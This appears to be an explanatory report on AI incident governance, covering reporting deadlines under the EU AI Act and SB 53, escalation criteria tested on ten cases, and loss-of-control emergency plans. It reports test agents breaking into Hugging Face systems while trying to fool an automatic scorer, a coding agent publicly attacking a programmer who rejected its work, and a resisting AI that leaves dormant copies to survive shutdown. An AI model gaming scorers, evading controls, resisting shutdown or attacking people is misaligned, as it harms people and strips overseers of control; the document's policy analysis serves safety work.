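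For example, a company might claim that its model can't help a programmer with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. If a user with no such training did this with the model's help, the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate the model and require all relevant companies to fix the weakness. Ortega based the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens.

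Existing laws wait for more harm and allow more time. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare their definitions and deadlines:

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
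| California's SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the July break-in caused neither. The break-in might still qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developers to get around controls. But that clause requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

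A deadline also can't help until the company knows what happened. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the last of them out. An earlier report would have been more useful. If OpenAI had claimed in a safety case that its test agents could not communicate, the alert of 27 June would have weakened that claim two weeks before the attack. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, and most of the attacking agents ran on an internal one. He notes that companies could write safety cases for internal use too, and the July attack is a good reason to require them to.

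### Testing escalation criteria on real incidents

Governments also need to decide which reports deserve an urgent response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for this and works through ten cases by hand. Some criteria concern the harm's severity, its reversibility and whether it crosses borders. Others cover near misses and groups of small incidents with a common cause. Help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control triggers escalation before any harm occurs.

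| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate for an international response | State-sponsored spying with Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian websites planting disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert other countries | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
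| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; Israeli military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in existing rules. Most rules require confirmed harm, even when a model's weights are stolen and the developer may never see how the thief uses them. They also assess incidents one at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up, such as Grok's deepfakes, which numbered about 6,700 an hour. Some thresholds are too vague for a developer to test, and others are too high for moderate harm to reach.

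The rules also focus on separate events and can miss ongoing conditions. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such rates and escalating when they rise abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

Ten cases are enough to expose gaps in the criteria but too few to show how often they would work. The team also judged its own criteria, and other assessors might have decided differently. Two of the results are hard to reconcile. The team reports that the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated because of their combined severity, but also that neither reached the required level in any single category of harm.

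### Emergency plans

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for emergencies in which regaining control would be extremely costly but possible. He recommends responding differently to accidents than to an AI that resists.

In an accident, AI systems might interact too fast for people to supervise them. Automatic circuit-breakers could disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. An AI that resists will adapt to each countermeasure, so people should check what is happening and authorise each stronger step. The first steps are isolating particular systems, then shutting down networks and datacentres. The last resort is cutting off power and industrial production, even if this causes catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse.

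Dormant copies of the AI may remain on other devices after it is contained, so people must remove them before they reconnect anything. Gruetzemacher also recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and power in advance, because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown that their country can survive.

His plan deliberately leaves out how to detect and verify an emergency. OpenAI failed at this in July, though it could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing.

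### False alarms and the wrong remedy

The more a shutdown costs relative to the harm it would prevent, the surer officials should be that the emergency is real before they act. If a shutdown costs C and would prevent harm H in a real emergency, it is worthwhile when the probability that the emergency is real exceeds C/H. Disconnecting one datacentre for $1 million to prevent $1 billion of harm is worthwhile at a probability above 0.1%. Cutting a country's power at a cost of $500 billion to prevent $1 trillion of harm requires a probability above 50%.

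The outages of November 2026 show why the stronger measures need verification. The Homeland Security Secretary raised the possibility that a superintelligence was responsible before investigators found ordinary faults. A government with a plan to cut off networks but no good way to check the cause could have done far more damage than the outages did.

Frequent alerts also burden the people who have to examine them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that this burden will grow as companies deploy more AI and more monitoring. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces the work but makes automated monitors miss more real incidents, and they already miss many. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

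People can be rightly alarmed by a warning shot and still choose the wrong remedy. For example, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* expects people to demand AI-assisted defence after a cyberattack. Anthropic argued in 2025, after hackers misused Claude, that defenders needed the same abilities. This is a reasonable argument for giving defenders better tools, but those tools would do nothing about misalignment. If the attack came from a hostile country during a crisis, people would probably be angry at that country and might want their own to develop AI faster.

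If investigators establish the cause quickly, as Ortega's agency would try to do, the government can more easily choose a remedy that fits. But companies, generals and campaigners will already have proposals prepared, and whoever reaches the government first may get theirs adopted before the investigation is finished.
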